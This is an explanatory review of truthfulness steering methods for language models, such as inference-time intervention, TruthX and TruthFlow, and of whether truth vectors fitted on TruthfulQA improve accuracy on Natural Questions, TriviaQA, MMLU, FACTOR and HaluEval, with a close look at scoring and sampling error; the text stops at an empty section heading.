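# Does truthfulness steering fitted on TruthfulQA improve accuracy on other factuality tests?

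## How truth vectors are fitted, and what it means for them to transfer

Truthfulness steering is a way to get more truthful answers from a large language model without retraining it. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Steering changes some of the activations while the model runs. Researchers usually collect true and false answers to a set of questions and look for a direction in activation space, called a truth vector, that points from the false answers towards the true ones. They then shift the activations in that direction each time the model produces a token.

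Researchers fit most truth vectors on one question set, TruthfulQA, and report most of the gains on the same set. Models in use have to answer other questions, so it matters whether those gains carry over. That depends on what the questions are like, how the scoring works and what the fitting procedure computes.

### The benchmark and its scores

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception. The questions span 38 categories, including health, law, superstitions and conspiracy theories. Most are one sentence long, and the median length is nine words. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror. The correct answer is that nothing in particular happens, but the answer from the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was that you will have seven years of bad luck. Each question comes with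 several true and several false reference answers and a source, often a Wikipedia page, that supports the true ones.

Lin and colleagues designed the TruthfulQA questions to elicit "imitative falsehoods", false statements that a model produces because they are common in the text it learned from. They tested their first questions on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write another 380 without testing them. They judge truth literally, so the claim that Libras have friendly personalities counts as false even if astrologers believe it. An answer counts as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would get a perfect score for truthfulness.

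For this reason the benchmark's main track, in which the model writes its own answer, has two scores. True is the share of answers that a judge labels truthful, and Info is the share that the judge labels informative, meaning that they reduce the uncertainty the question raises. Lin and colleagues judged the answers themselves and also trained a version of GPT-3 to do it more cheaply. Later papers have relied on various judge models.

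Many papers report True\*Info, the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. This product can differ greatly from the share of answers that are both true and informative. With a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, GPT-3 scored 58.1% on True and 63.3% on Info, which multiply to about 37%, but only 21.4% of its answers were both. The two qualities tend to occur in different answers, since an evasion is true but uninformative and a confidently stated myth is informative but false. The one person Lin and colleagues recruited as a human baseline gave true answers to 94% of the questions and answers that were both true and informative to 87%.

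In the multiple-choice track, the experimenter appends each prepared answer to the question and adds up the log probabilities the model assigns to the answer's tokens, as *TruthFlow* (2025) describes. The model doesn't generate any text. These sums give two scores, MC1 and MC2, which *LoFiT* (2024) defines in line with the benchmark's original code. For MC1, the model gets one point if the single best answer has a higher probability than every false answer (the distractors), and zero otherwise. MC2 is the share of probability that falls on all the true answers together. Both scores are averaged over the questions.

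The short list below shows how that works for the mirror question, using invented answers and probabilities. Real sentences have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter.

| Prepared answer | Label | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular happens | true, best | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| The glass breaks | true | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| You will have seven years of bad luck | false | 0.030 | 0.018 |
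| Someone in the house will die | false | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| You will see a ghost | false | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Before steering, the best answer has a lower probability (0.020) than the "seven years of bad luck" answer (0.030), so MC1 is 0. The two true answers hold 0.030 out of a total of 0.080, so MC2 is 0.375. After steering, the best answer ranks first, so MC1 rises to 1, while MC2 rises to 0.030 / 0.068, or 0.44. Both scores improve only because one distractor became less probable; the true answers are no more probable than before. The table also doesn't show what the model would write on its own.

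Papers also define MC2 differently. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) defines it as the proportion of questions on which the true answers together outweigh the false ones. The mirror question then scores 0 both before steering (0.030 for true answers against 0.050 for false ones) and after it (0.030 against 0.038). MC2 scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the definitions match. MC1 also has a common variant. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, by the benchmark's makers, reports that it has become common to show a model all the options at once and ask it to pick one, whereas MC1 compares the probabilities the model gives to each answer separately.

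Lin and colleagues treated written answers as the main task, but multiple choice has stayed popular because it is cheap to run and needs no judge. *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (2024) gives this reason for preferring MC1 and MC2, and *No One Size Fits All* (2026) still uses MC1 as its main measure. But TurnTrout (2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice format without seeing the question.

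### Inference-time intervention, step by step

Much of this literature builds on inference-time intervention (ITI), a method that works on a model's attention heads. Li, Patel and colleagues developed it in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) using LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters.

LLaMA, like nearly all similar models, is a transformer. A transformer keeps a list of activations for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from the stream and adds it back in. Part of this computation happens in attention heads, which run in parallel. Each head condenses information from earlier tokens into a short vector that feeds into the stream. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads, and ITI changes the output of a few dozen of them.

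The procedure has five steps.

1. Li and colleagues break TruthfulQA up into 5,918 pairs of a question and one answer, each with a label, true or false. They run every pair through the model and record the output of every head at the last token, the point at which the model has processed the whole answer.
2. For each head they train a linear probe. This is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the head's output numbers and converts it into a probability that the answer is true. Four fifths of the pairs serve for training and the rest for checking. On the pairs held back for checking, many heads turn out to be no better than a coin toss. The best one, the 18th head in the 14th layer, gets 83.3% right.
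3. They rank the heads by this accuracy and keep the top K. All other heads stay as they were.
4. For each head that they keep, they average its outputs over the true pairs, average them over the false pairs, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is the mean-difference direction, the truth vector of that head. They also measure how widely the head's outputs normally spread along this direction, as a standard deviation.
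5. When the model answers a new question, they add the direction to the head's output, multiplied by the standard deviation and by a strength α. They do this again at every token until the answer is complete.

In symbols, let *z* be the short vector that head *h* would normally pass on. ITI puts a shifted vector in its place:

$$\tilde{z}_h = z_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h$$

The layer's attention step then adds the outputs of all its heads to the residual stream *x*, just as it would without steering:

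$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \sum_{h} Q_h\,\tilde{z}_h$$

Here *Q* maps a head's short vector back into the larger space of the stream. The term with α in the first formula is the intervention, and without it the formula describes the ordinary model. θ is the truth vector, which can be treated as having length one because the formula uses only its direction, and σ is the standard deviation along that direction. For every head outside the top K, θ is zero.

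ITI amounts to adding one fixed vector per layer, whether the question is about mirrors or the capital of Peru. Li and colleagues point out that one can therefore write these vectors permanently into the model's bias terms.

Li and colleagues also tried steering along the probe's weights, but the mean difference worked better. Steering along the mean difference raised LLaMA-7B's True\*Info from 30.5% to 42.3%, while the probe's weights raised it to 34.8%. A random direction barely changed it (31.2%), even at 20 standard deviations. So the direction that best separates true from false answers is not the one that best changes what the model writes. Mean differences are now the most frequently used form of steering vector, according to Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025) in *DISCO*, who cite several comparisons in which they performed better than the alternatives. However, *DISCO* multiplies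 α by the raw difference between the means, while Li and colleagues measure it in standard deviations, so α values from the two papers are not directly comparable.

Li and colleagues chose the original settings, K = 48 and α = 15, by trying a range of values on a small part of TruthfulQA, with 5% of the questions for fitting and another 5% for validation. (Their comparison of directions lists an α of 20 for the mean difference, under a different protocol.) As the strength α increases, True\*Info first rises and then falls, because the model answers "I have no comment" more and more often.

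The paper's best-known result is that steering doubled the True\*Info score, which is called "truthfulness" in the abstract, from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions. Alpaca's True score rose by a similar amount, from 32.7% to 66.6%, so the choice of score hardly matters for that model. It matters more for Vicuna, another model trained from LLaMA-7B, whose True score rose from 55.6% to 88.6% while its True\*Info score rose only from 51.5% to 74.0%. Dividing True\*Info by True gives an Info score of about 93% before steering and 84% after it, so part of Vicuna's gain in truthfulness came with less informative answers.

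Li and colleagues stress that TruthfulQA does not cover everything people mean by "truth", and that they are concerned with one part of it, avoiding common human misconceptions. Lin and colleagues had already cautioned that a good score on their benchmark does not imply truthfulness in a specialised domain. The "truth" in "truth vector" is thus shorthand for whatever separates the true from the false answers in the data used to fit it.

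### What can change between fitting and testing

For their main results, Li and colleagues fit a vector on one half of TruthfulQA and score the model on the other half, then swap the halves, so they never test a vector on the questions used to fit it. But the same three people wrote both halves, in the same style and with the same intent to mislead. A good score therefore shows that the vector works on more TruthfulQA questions, but not that it transfers to other tests.

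Beyond that, a researcher can either transfer the vector or refit it. Vector transfer means applying the vector fitted on TruthfulQA, with the same heads and strength, to another dataset. Refitting means repeating the five steps with new labelled answers or a new model. If someone fits a vector on half of a trivia quiz and finds a gain on the other half, this shows that the method works on trivia, but not whether a vector fitted on misconceptions about mirrors and vampires would have helped with the quiz. Both kinds of experiment can appear in a paper under the heading "generalisation", and refitting is tempting because ITI needs only a few hundred labelled examples.

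An intermediate option is to keep the direction and retune α on the new dataset. This test is more lenient than it looks. An α of zero gives the unsteered model, so if zero is among the candidates, the best α can't do worse than no steering on the data used to choose it.

The original vector can be reused unchanged on a new dataset. A gain would mean that the push away from popular myths also helps with questions that don't involve a myth, such as who wrote a given book. A failure is harder to interpret, because the vector may be specific to misconceptions or the model may never have learned the facts in question. ITI is meant for cases where the information is present in the activations but doesn't reach the output (on TruthfulQA, Li and colleagues put the gap between the probes' accuracy and that of the written answers at 40 percentage points). Pushing along a fixed direction can't supply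 the name of an author the model has never encountered. If the researcher refits the vector on the new dataset, a gain shows only that this dataset also has a direction between its true and false answers, and that moving along it helps there.

**A new answer format.** The answer format can change without a new vector or new questions, and TruthfulQA alone shows how much this matters. When Li and colleagues fitted ITI for LLaMA-7B on 5% of the questions, True\*Info rose from 30.5% to 43.5%, while multiple-choice accuracy went from 25.7% to 25.9%. For Alpaca, the doubling in written answers came with a rise in multiple-choice accuracy from 27.8% to 31.9%. The two formats measure different effects of the same intervention. A multiple-choice gain shows that the model ranks the prepared answers differently, which can happen because a wrong answer has become less likely, as in the mirror example.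 A gain in written answers is closer to what a user would notice, but some of it may come from the model declining to answer. A vector that helps on a new dataset in one format therefore still needs to be tested in the other.

Researchers can also reuse the vector on longer answers, but the intervention is not quite the same because ITI acts at every token. It steers a one-sentence answer perhaps fifteen times and a page-long biography several hundred times, and the model continues from the text it has already been steered to write. A strength that suits a sentence may therefore be too strong for a page. The labels used for fitting also belong to short answers that are true or false as a whole, whereas a long text mixes correct and incorrect claims. Lin and colleagues say that TruthfulQA does not cover long-form writing. A common measure for such texts is FActScore, the share of a text's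 separate factual claims that a reference source supports. If the score rises, the vector may have corrected errors, or the model may just have made fewer claims and kept to safe ones. Readers need the number of claims as well as the score to tell which happened.

Researchers normally refit truth vectors for each new model. A truth vector is a list of numbers that has meaning only in the activation space of the model it came from, and the 18th head in the 14th layer of LLaMA-7B has no natural counterpart in Google's Gemma. Torop and colleagues therefore compute separate vectors for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Li and colleagues found new directions even for Alpaca and Vicuna, although the old vectors had the right dimensions, since both models have heads of the same number and size as LLaMA-7B. Success on a new model is good evidence for the method, because it suggests that many models have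 heads whose outputs separate true from false answers, and that shifting those outputs has an effect. But if the new model is also tested on TruthfulQA, the result is not evidence about other kinds of question.

Published experiments often change several of these things at once, so what a result shows depends on the details. For example, an experiment that fits a vector for Gemma on a trivia dataset and tests it on more trivia uses a new dataset and a new model, and its result has no bearing on vectors fitted on TruthfulQA. Direct evidence has to come from experiments that apply an unchanged TruthfulQA vector to other questions. Li and colleagues ran three of these in their original paper, all in multiple-choice format.

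## Multiple-choice tests on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and MMLU

Li and colleagues steered LLaMA-7B on all three tests with the heads, directions and strength they had chosen for TruthfulQA, and they did not adapt the prompts. Natural Questions consists of 3,610 real Google queries with answers and supporting Wikipedia pages. TriviaQA has 95,000 question-answer pairs from trivia enthusiasts, and MMLU covers 57 subjects across the sciences, humanities and social sciences.

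On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, LLaMA-7B had to answer from what it had learned in training, with no documents to consult. These two datasets supply a correct answer to each question but no wrong ones, so Li and colleagues asked GPT-4, a much stronger model, to write the "most plausible sounding but false" answer to each question. LLaMA-7B scored a point whenever it gave the correct answer a higher probability than the false one. MMLU already has four options per question, and Li and colleagues used a standard evaluation program for it.

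Accuracy rose on all three tests. The three right-hand columns of this table are calculated from the scores that Li and colleagues report.

| Test | Unsteered (%) | Steered (%) | Gain in points | Gain relative to unsteered score | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 46.6 | 51.3 | 4.7 | 10% | 9% |
| TriviaQA | 89.6 | 91.1 | 1.5 | 2% | 14% |
| MMLU | 35.71 | 40.16 | 4.45 | 12% | 7% |

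Li and colleagues call the improvement on Natural Questions and TriviaQA "not large" and conclude that ITI does no harm on these questions and may transfer at least in part. They consider generalisation to other datasets, ideally in realistic chats, the most important subject for future research.

They also describe the MMLU gain as the stronger one and suggest that MMLU resembles TruthfulQA in its format and questions. But MMLU gained the most only as a proportion of its unsteered score. Natural Questions gained slightly more in percentage points, and TriviaQA had the largest proportional drop in errors, so the MMLU gain may not need a special explanation.

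### What GPT-4's false answers measure

Li and colleagues describe a test in which each question from Natural Questions has two candidate answers, the dataset's answer and a false one from GPT-4, so guessing would score 50%. The unsteered model scored 46.6%, which means it chose the false answer on more than half of the questions. Steering raised its score to roughly 50%.

The gains on TriviaQA and MMLU are evidence that the vector does not simply scramble the model's preferences without regard to truth. Scrambling pulls any two-way test towards 50%, so it could explain the gain on Natural Questions, where the score started below 50%. But it would have lowered TriviaQA from 89.6% towards 50% and MMLU from 35.71% towards 25%, and both rose under the same vector at the same strength.

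GPT-4's instructions probably explain part of the low starting score. If LLaMA-7B never learned who played a minor character in a television series, it can only compare how well the two names fit the sentence. GPT-4 had to find a name that fits well, while the real actor may be obscure, so a model without the relevant knowledge can do worse than chance. The score depends on how plausible the false answers are as well as on what the model knows.

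Natural Questions and TriviaQA had no tempting false answers until Li and colleagues added some, written by GPT-4. This made both datasets more like TruthfulQA, which is built around tempting falsehoods. A vector that makes the most natural-sounding answer less probable could therefore help on all three. The resemblance is limited, because people often repeat the myths in TruthfulQA, whereas GPT-4 made up its false answers on request. Still, the two datasets are an easier test of whether the vector generalizes than the phrase "a different dataset" suggests.

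Another problem is that every correct answer came from the dataset and every false one from GPT-4. If the two sources differ in wording, the wording alone separates true from false. They could easily differ in length, and each extra token lowers an answer's total log probability. If the dataset's answer is "14 December 1972" and GPT-4's is "1969", the false answer has an advantage because it is shorter.

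Steering can change how likely a model is to give long answers. Li and colleagues print LLaMA-7B's answers to a TruthfulQA riddle about a venture capitalist called Steve. The unsteered model answered "Steve Jobs." With ITI, it answered with a full sentence about Steve Jobs, Apple and NeXT. Both answers are wrong, because the riddle was about Steve Jurvetson. Many of the other steered answers are also longer than the originals. A vector that makes longer answers more probable would raise the score on Natural Questions if the correct answers there tend to be longer than the incorrect ones, and lower it if they tend to be shorter.

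Li and colleagues don't report the lengths of the candidate answers. One could check for cues such as length with a classifier that never sees the question, as TurnTrout did for TruthfulQA. One could also steer with a random direction of the same size, a control that Li and colleagues ran on TruthfulQA but don't report for the three transfer tests.

The gap between the two datasets is another reason to examine the candidate answers. LLaMA-7B scored 89.6% on TriviaQA and 46.6% on Natural Questions, although GPT-4 wrote the false answers for both under the same instruction. The model may know far more trivia than answers to Google queries. Trivia questions also tend to contain more clues, and short search queries can be ambiguous enough that GPT-4's "false" answer is defensible. Li and colleagues do not discuss the gap, and the scores alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

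MMLU is the cleanest of the three tests because its wrong options existed before the experiment and GPT-4 did not write them. Before steering, however, LLaMA-7B scores only about 11 points above chance on it. A model that close to chance can also improve for reasons unrelated to truthfulness, such as no longer picking one position in the list too often. A breakdown of its choices by position would show whether this happened.

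Experimenters can do without invented distractors altogether if they let the model write its own answers, as *TruthFlow* does.

### Sampling error

Even with perfect distractors, some of a gain could be luck, because a different sample of questions would have given a somewhat different score. The usual measure of this is the standard error. For a model that gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, it is

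$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score near 50% on 3,610 questions has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two independent runs is √2 times as large, or about 1.2 points. As a rule of thumb, chance rarely produces differences of more than two standard errors.

The gain of 4.7 points on Natural Questions (95% confidence interval about 2.4 to 7.0) is four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be luck. The unsteered score is also four standard errors below 50%, so the model really did favour GPT-4's answers. But the steered score is only 1.3 points above 50%, or about one and a half standard errors. The evidence that steering improved accuracy is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the steered model beats guessing.

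Li and colleagues don't state how many TriviaQA questions they scored, which matters because the gain is only 1.5 points. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference would be 1.3 points and the gain could easily be noise. With all 95,000, the standard error would be about 0.14 points. The gain would exceed two standard errors with roughly 3,100 questions or more. The MMLU gain would need only about 950 questions to do so, an average of 17 for each of the 57 subjects, so sampling error is a minor worry there.

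All of this treats the two runs as if they had involved different questions. In fact the steered and unsteered models answered the same ones, and a paired test makes use of that. It ignores every question on which both models were right or both were wrong. What counts is the number *b* of questions that went from wrong to right and the number *c* that went from right to wrong. The gain is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is

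$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

On Natural Questions, a gain of 4.7 points means that *b* exceeds *c* by about 170. Suppose steering changed the outcome on 360 questions, a tenth of the total, correcting 265 (*b*) and spoiling 95 (*c*). The standard error would then be 0.5 points, compared with 1.2 in the unpaired calculation, and the gain would be nine standard errors. The unpaired calculation in effect assumes that steering changed the outcome on about half of all questions, far more than one would expect from a small change to the same model.

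The transfer table gives only final scores, not how many answers the vector corrected and how many it spoiled. A vector that corrected 170 answers and spoiled none would produce the same line in the table as one that corrected 670 and spoiled 500, even though the second would introduce 500 new errors. Li and colleagues do publish these counts for the categories of TruthfulQA. In advertising, for instance, six answers became true and two became false.

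Sampling error also accounts only for the choice of questions. GPT-4 could have written different false answers, and fitting on a different half of TruthfulQA could have produced a slightly different vector. Another group's attempt at the Natural Questions test suggests that such details affect the results.

### Truth Forest on Natural Questions

*Truth Forest* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) modifies ITI in two ways. Li and colleagues fit their vectors on activations at the end of a finished answer, but during generation the model is mostly in the middle of one. Chen and colleagues therefore cut each training answer off at a random point and record the heads' outputs there, a step they call Random Peek. This changes which heads appear informative. Only 19 of the 48 best heads for their first direction are also among the 48 best at the last token.

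The method also trains several probes for each head instead of one. A training penalty keeps the probes' directions nearly at right angles to each other, so that each captures information the earlier ones missed. The method then combines the directions into one, giving each about 2.7 times the weight of the next. The remaining steps are like ITI's.

On TruthfulQA, this raised LLaMA-7B's True\*Info from 29.6% to 50.2%, compared with 42.1% for ITI. Nearly all of the gain came from Random Peek, which reached 49.7% without the extra probes.

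For the transfer test, Chen and colleagues followed Li and colleagues in using a GPT-4 answer as the distractor. Accuracy on Natural Questions went from 43.9% to 44.3%, which is effectively no change, though Chen and colleagues see potential for generalisation in it. If they scored all 3,610 questions, the gain is about 14 questions, or a third of an unpaired standard error. It would be significant in a paired test only if steering had changed the outcome on about 50 questions or fewer.

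ITI gained 4.7 points on Natural Questions, while Truth Forest, which did better on TruthfulQA, gained almost nothing. The strength of the steering may be part of the reason. Both papers use Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far steering shifts the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary web text. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, it is 0.28 for ITI with mean-difference directions and 0.05 for Truth Forest with its blended probes. Steering that barely changes the model on ordinary text may also leave most of its trivia answers unchanged. Truth Forest's advantage on TruthfulQA was also in written answers. The two methods scored about the same in multiple choice, at 28.8% for Truth Forest and 29.0% for ITI, so there was little reason to expect Truth Forest to do better on a multiple-choice transfer test.

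The unsteered scores don't match either. Li and colleagues report 46.6% for LLaMA-7B, and Chen and colleagues report 43.9% for a baseline that they don't name in the table, though LLaMA-7B is their paper's main model. Scoring prepared answers involves no randomness, so the model, questions, candidate answers or prompt must have differed. The difference of 2.7 points is almost seven times the gain from Truth Forest and more than half the gain from ITI.

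Chen and colleagues did not run ITI in their version of the test, so it is unclear whether Truth Forest transfers less well than ITI or whether ITI would also have gained nothing under their conditions.

### Steering with backtracking

Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025) supply the missing comparison in *Steering When Necessary*. They tested plain ITI and their own method on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, using Llama-2-7B-Chat, the chat version of Meta's successor to LLaMA-7B.

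Cheng and colleagues object that ITI steers every answer equally strongly, including those that were already right. Their method uses the model's activations to determine, at each token, whether to steer at all. Other researchers had already tried to vary the strength of steering. *Adaptive Activation Steering* (2024), for example, combines several vectors with an adjustable strength.

They train and rank probes as in ITI and keep the best 24 heads, but the probes then have a second job as a monitor. After each new token, they estimate from the heads' outputs how likely it is that the answer is going wrong, and the method averages these estimates into one probability *p*. As long as *p* stays below a threshold β, the model writes on undisturbed. If *p* exceeds the threshold, the method deletes the last ten tokens and has the model write them again with steering switched on. The strength of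 the steering is

$$r = \begin{cases} p\,\alpha & \text{if } p > \beta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a threshold of 0.4 and an α of 60, an estimate of 0.35 leads to no steering, while an estimate of 0.55 leads to a strength of 33. These strengths are not comparable with ITI's because the formula doesn't include a standard deviation. Cheng and colleagues delete tokens because the model has usually already generated the wrong name or date by the time the monitor detects a problem.

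For the transfer test they took the probes and vectors from TruthfulQA and applied them to the other two datasets. They report MC2 scores.

| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Natural Questions (MC2, %) | TriviaQA (MC2, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 49.54 | 61.22 |
| ITI | 56.50 | 66.49 |
| Steering with backtracking | 59.25 | 67.55 |

Most of the improvement comes from plain ITI, which adds 7.0 points on Natural Questions and 5.3 on TriviaQA. The monitor and backtracking add another 2.8 and 1.1. If Cheng and colleagues scored all 3,610 questions in Natural Questions, the standard error of each gain there is at most 1.2 points, because each question's MC2 lies between 0 and 1. ITI's gain is then at least 5.9 standard errors, and the further gain from the monitor and backtracking is at least 2.3. ITI's gains here are its largest transfer gains on either dataset, and they come from a different group and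 model.

However, one can't compare them directly with the gains in the original paper. With two candidates, MC2 is the correct answer's share of their combined probability. If that share rises from 20% to 40% on a question, MC2 rises by 20 points but accuracy stays at zero, because the false answer is still more probable. An average gain of 7 points could therefore occur whether many correct answers rose above 50% or none did. Cheng and colleagues give no accuracy figures for these two datasets.

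It is also unclear how closely their "ITI" matches the original. On TruthfulQA, a version of their own method that used the same strength for every answer had the same scores as their ITI row, so that row is probably their own implementation with the monitor switched off. Their main method steers along the probe's weights. If the ITI row does too, it is the variant that Li and colleagues had found less effective than steering along the mean difference.

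Cheng and colleagues list the ranges they searched for strengths and thresholds on TruthfulQA, but they mention only the probes and vectors when describing the transfer test. They may have kept the same strengths and thresholds or chosen new ones. Choosing new ones would make the test more lenient.

Multiple-choice tests also raise a problem specific to the method of Cheng and colleagues. Their monitor reads the answer as well as the question, and these tests supply the candidate answers. If the monitor flags the false candidate but not the correct one, the method steers the model only while it scores the false candidate. If steering makes that candidate less probable, MC2 goes up. But the two probabilities now come from different versions of the model, so the score partly measures how well the probes distinguish true answers from false ones. This can't raise the score when the model has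 to write its own answer. The problem arises only if Cheng and colleagues scored the candidates in the way their method suggests, and it does not affect the ITI row, where the model is steered in the same way for both candidates.

From these results, Cheng and colleagues conclude that the probes and vectors capture "general real-world truth features" and are not specific to one domain. That is a much bolder reading than the one Li and colleagues gave of similar numbers. Two sets of short factual questions in the same format can't carry it, especially if the distractors again came from GPT-4. (Cheng and colleagues write only that they follow Li and colleagues in using multiple choice.)

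The same paper has a second table with much larger gains, but these appear to come from refitting, so they don't count as vector transfer. Across six multiple-choice tasks, the new method raises average accuracy from 65.1% to 78.8%. On StoryCloze, where the model chooses the sensible ending to a short story, accuracy rises from 60.2% to 93.5%. For these tasks, Cheng and colleagues searched separately through 104 combinations of strength, from 0 to 250, and four thresholds. Later in the paper, they introduce the test on Natural Questions and TriviaQA as the one that uses vectors from TruthfulQA.

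Most of the six tasks do not test factual knowledge. In one, the model judges whether a film review is positive, and in another it identifies what a pronoun refers to. The exception is MMLU, where the new method gained 2.2 points and ITI gained nothing, staying at 60.2%. This result doesn't confirm the 4.45-point gain that Li and colleagues found, but it doesn't contradict it either, since the model and settings differ.

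### TruthX on FACTOR

FACTOR is closer to ordinary text than the tests so far, which pair a question with short answers. The model receives the beginning of a passage and several possible continuations, only one of which is factually correct. It scores a point if it assigns the correct one the highest probability. One part of the benchmark draws on Wikipedia (2,994 examples) and another on news articles (1,036 examples).

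The relevant experiment uses TruthX (Zhang, Yu and Feng, 2024), a more elaborate relative of ITI. TruthX is based on the idea that a model's activations mix what a sentence is about with whether it is true. It trains an autoencoder, a small neural network that translates activations into two other representations, a "semantic" space for meaning and a "truthful" space for truth, and back again. During training, contrastive learning moves examples with the same truth label together in the truthful space and examples with different labels apart. To steer the model, TruthX shifts the representation in the truthful space along a direction called the truth vector, then translates the result back into activations, ideally without changing the meaning.

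TruthX edits whole attention and feed-forward modules, whereas ITI works on single attention heads. A 32-layer model has 64 modules, one of each kind per layer, and TruthX selects the ten whose activations best separate true from false answers. The code release, ICTNLP's *TruthX*, includes two trained versions for each language model, one for each half of TruthfulQA. The method raised TruthfulQA scores by an average of 20% across 13 models.

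Hu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning*, tested the published TruthX weights for Llama-2-7B on FACTOR. They also combined TruthX with their own proposed method, which trains the model further on question-answer data. Their results therefore allow a comparison with and without steering for both the original model and the further-trained one.

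| Model | News, unsteered (%) | News, TruthX (%) | Wikipedia, unsteered (%) | Wikipedia, TruthX (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 72.20 | 63.70 | 58.65 | 62.26 |
| Llama-2-7B with additional training | 74.90 | 65.44 | 61.06 | 63.66 |

On Llama-2-7B, TruthX raised accuracy by 3.6 points on the Wikipedia passages and lowered it by 8.5 points on the news passages. Hu and colleagues describe the Wikipedia increase as 5 points, but their table doesn't support that figure. The unpaired standard errors are about 1.3 points for Wikipedia and 2.0 for news, so neither change looks like chance. In the model with additional training, the Wikipedia score rose by 2.6 points and the news score fell by 9.5. Because the pattern repeats, an error in a single row of the table is an unlikely explanation.

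TruthX answered about 108 more Wikipedia examples correctly, but about 88 fewer news examples. This raised accuracy over the whole benchmark by half a point, but that average hides the large loss on news. The news result is the clearest case so far of a method fitted on TruthfulQA lowering accuracy on a multiple-choice test.

Hu and colleagues suspect that TruthX overfits its training data. That could explain why it fails on new material, but not why it helps on Wikipedia and fails on news. The strength of the edit could also matter. ICTNLP sets it to 4.5 for multiple choice on TruthfulQA and to 1.0 when the model writes its own answers. Hu and colleagues report using 4.5 for TruthfulQA and give no separate value for FACTOR. If they also used 4.5 there, they tested continuations of running text with a setting meant for short prepared answers. A run at 1.0 would show how much of the loss on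 news comes from the edit's direction and how much from its strength.

Their table also includes ITI, but the rows for LLaMA-7B with and without it probably don't belong to the same model. The unsteered LLaMA-7B scores 58.40% on news and 58.55% on Wikipedia, and the row for LLaMA-7B with ITI has 53.28% and 43.82%. The ITI row also lists an MC1 of 34.64% on TruthfulQA, while Li and colleagues never got LLaMA-7B above 28.8% with ITI alone. Hu and colleagues write that they used openly available models for this row, and the model that Li and colleagues offer for download is an edited Llama-2-7B-Chat. If that is the model behind the row, the drop of almost 15 points on Wikipedia is the difference between a steered chat model and an older model that had no chat training, so it doesn't measure the effect of ITI on either model.

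## The same questions answered in the model's own words

In all the tests so far, the model only assigned probabilities to answers the experimenters supplied, whereas in ordinary use it has to write its own. Hanyu Wang and colleagues tested written answers in *TruthFlow*, which introduces a steering method of the same name. They trained TruthFlow on all of TruthfulQA and compared it with ITI and with no steering on three other datasets, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with eight billion parameters.

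Two of the datasets were Natural Questions and TriviaQA, in the versions that Li and colleagues had released for ITI, with 3,610 questions each. The questions are therefore the same as in the original multiple-choice tests, but both the format and the model are different. (If Li and colleagues also scored all 3,610 TriviaQA questions, their gain of 1.5 points was about 2.2 unpaired standard errors, so it was probably not luck.)

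The third dataset was the question-answering part of HaluEval, which has 10,000 questions from existing collections such as HotpotQA. Each question comes with a relevant passage, a correct answer and a false answer written by ChatGPT. The prompt contained only the question and an instruction to answer concisely, and Llama-3 could generate up to 256 tokens.

GPT-4 then labelled the answers. For Natural Questions and TriviaQA, it had to decide whether an answer was closer to the correct or the false examples, using its own knowledge if neither fitted. For HaluEval, it also saw the passage and had to decide whether the answer was correct. The label True therefore means something different on these tests than on TruthfulQA. A reply of "I have no comment" counts as true on TruthfulQA, but it should be marked incorrect under the HaluEval instructions and could be labelled true or false under the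 other two.

The table shows the results in percent. Wang and colleagues report True and True\*Info, and dividing the second by the first gives Info.

| Dataset | Steering | True | Info | True\*Info |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | None | 36.74 | 92.2 | 33.86 |
| HaluEval | ITI | 25.76 | 62.6 | 16.13 |
| HaluEval | TruthFlow | 36.82 | 92.0 | 33.87 |
| Natural Questions | None | 57.78 | 87.2 | 50.36 |
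| Natural Questions | ITI | 49.22 | 77.3 | 38.07 |
| Natural Questions | TruthFlow | 58.01 | 88.3 | 51.21 |
| TriviaQA | None | 64.02 | 86.6 | 55.43 |
| TriviaQA | ITI | 58.56 | 80.0 | 46.85 |
| TriviaQA | TruthFlow | 64.90 | 87.0 | 56.49 |

ITI lowered every score. The True score fell by 11.0 points on HaluEval, 8.6 on Natural Questions and 5.5 on TriviaQA, and the Info score fell by about 30, 10 and 7 points respectively.

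Wang and colleagues give the size of each dataset but not the number of answers they scored. The percentages suggest that they scored all of Natural Questions and TriviaQA. All six True scores on these datasets correspond to a whole number of answers out of 3,610 (57.78% is 2,086 answers, for example), which would happen by chance about once in 450 times. If so, ITI's drops in True score are about seven standard errors on Natural Questions and almost five on TriviaQA. If they also scored all 10,000 HaluEval questions, the drop there is 17 standard errors.

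### Wrong answers or missing answers

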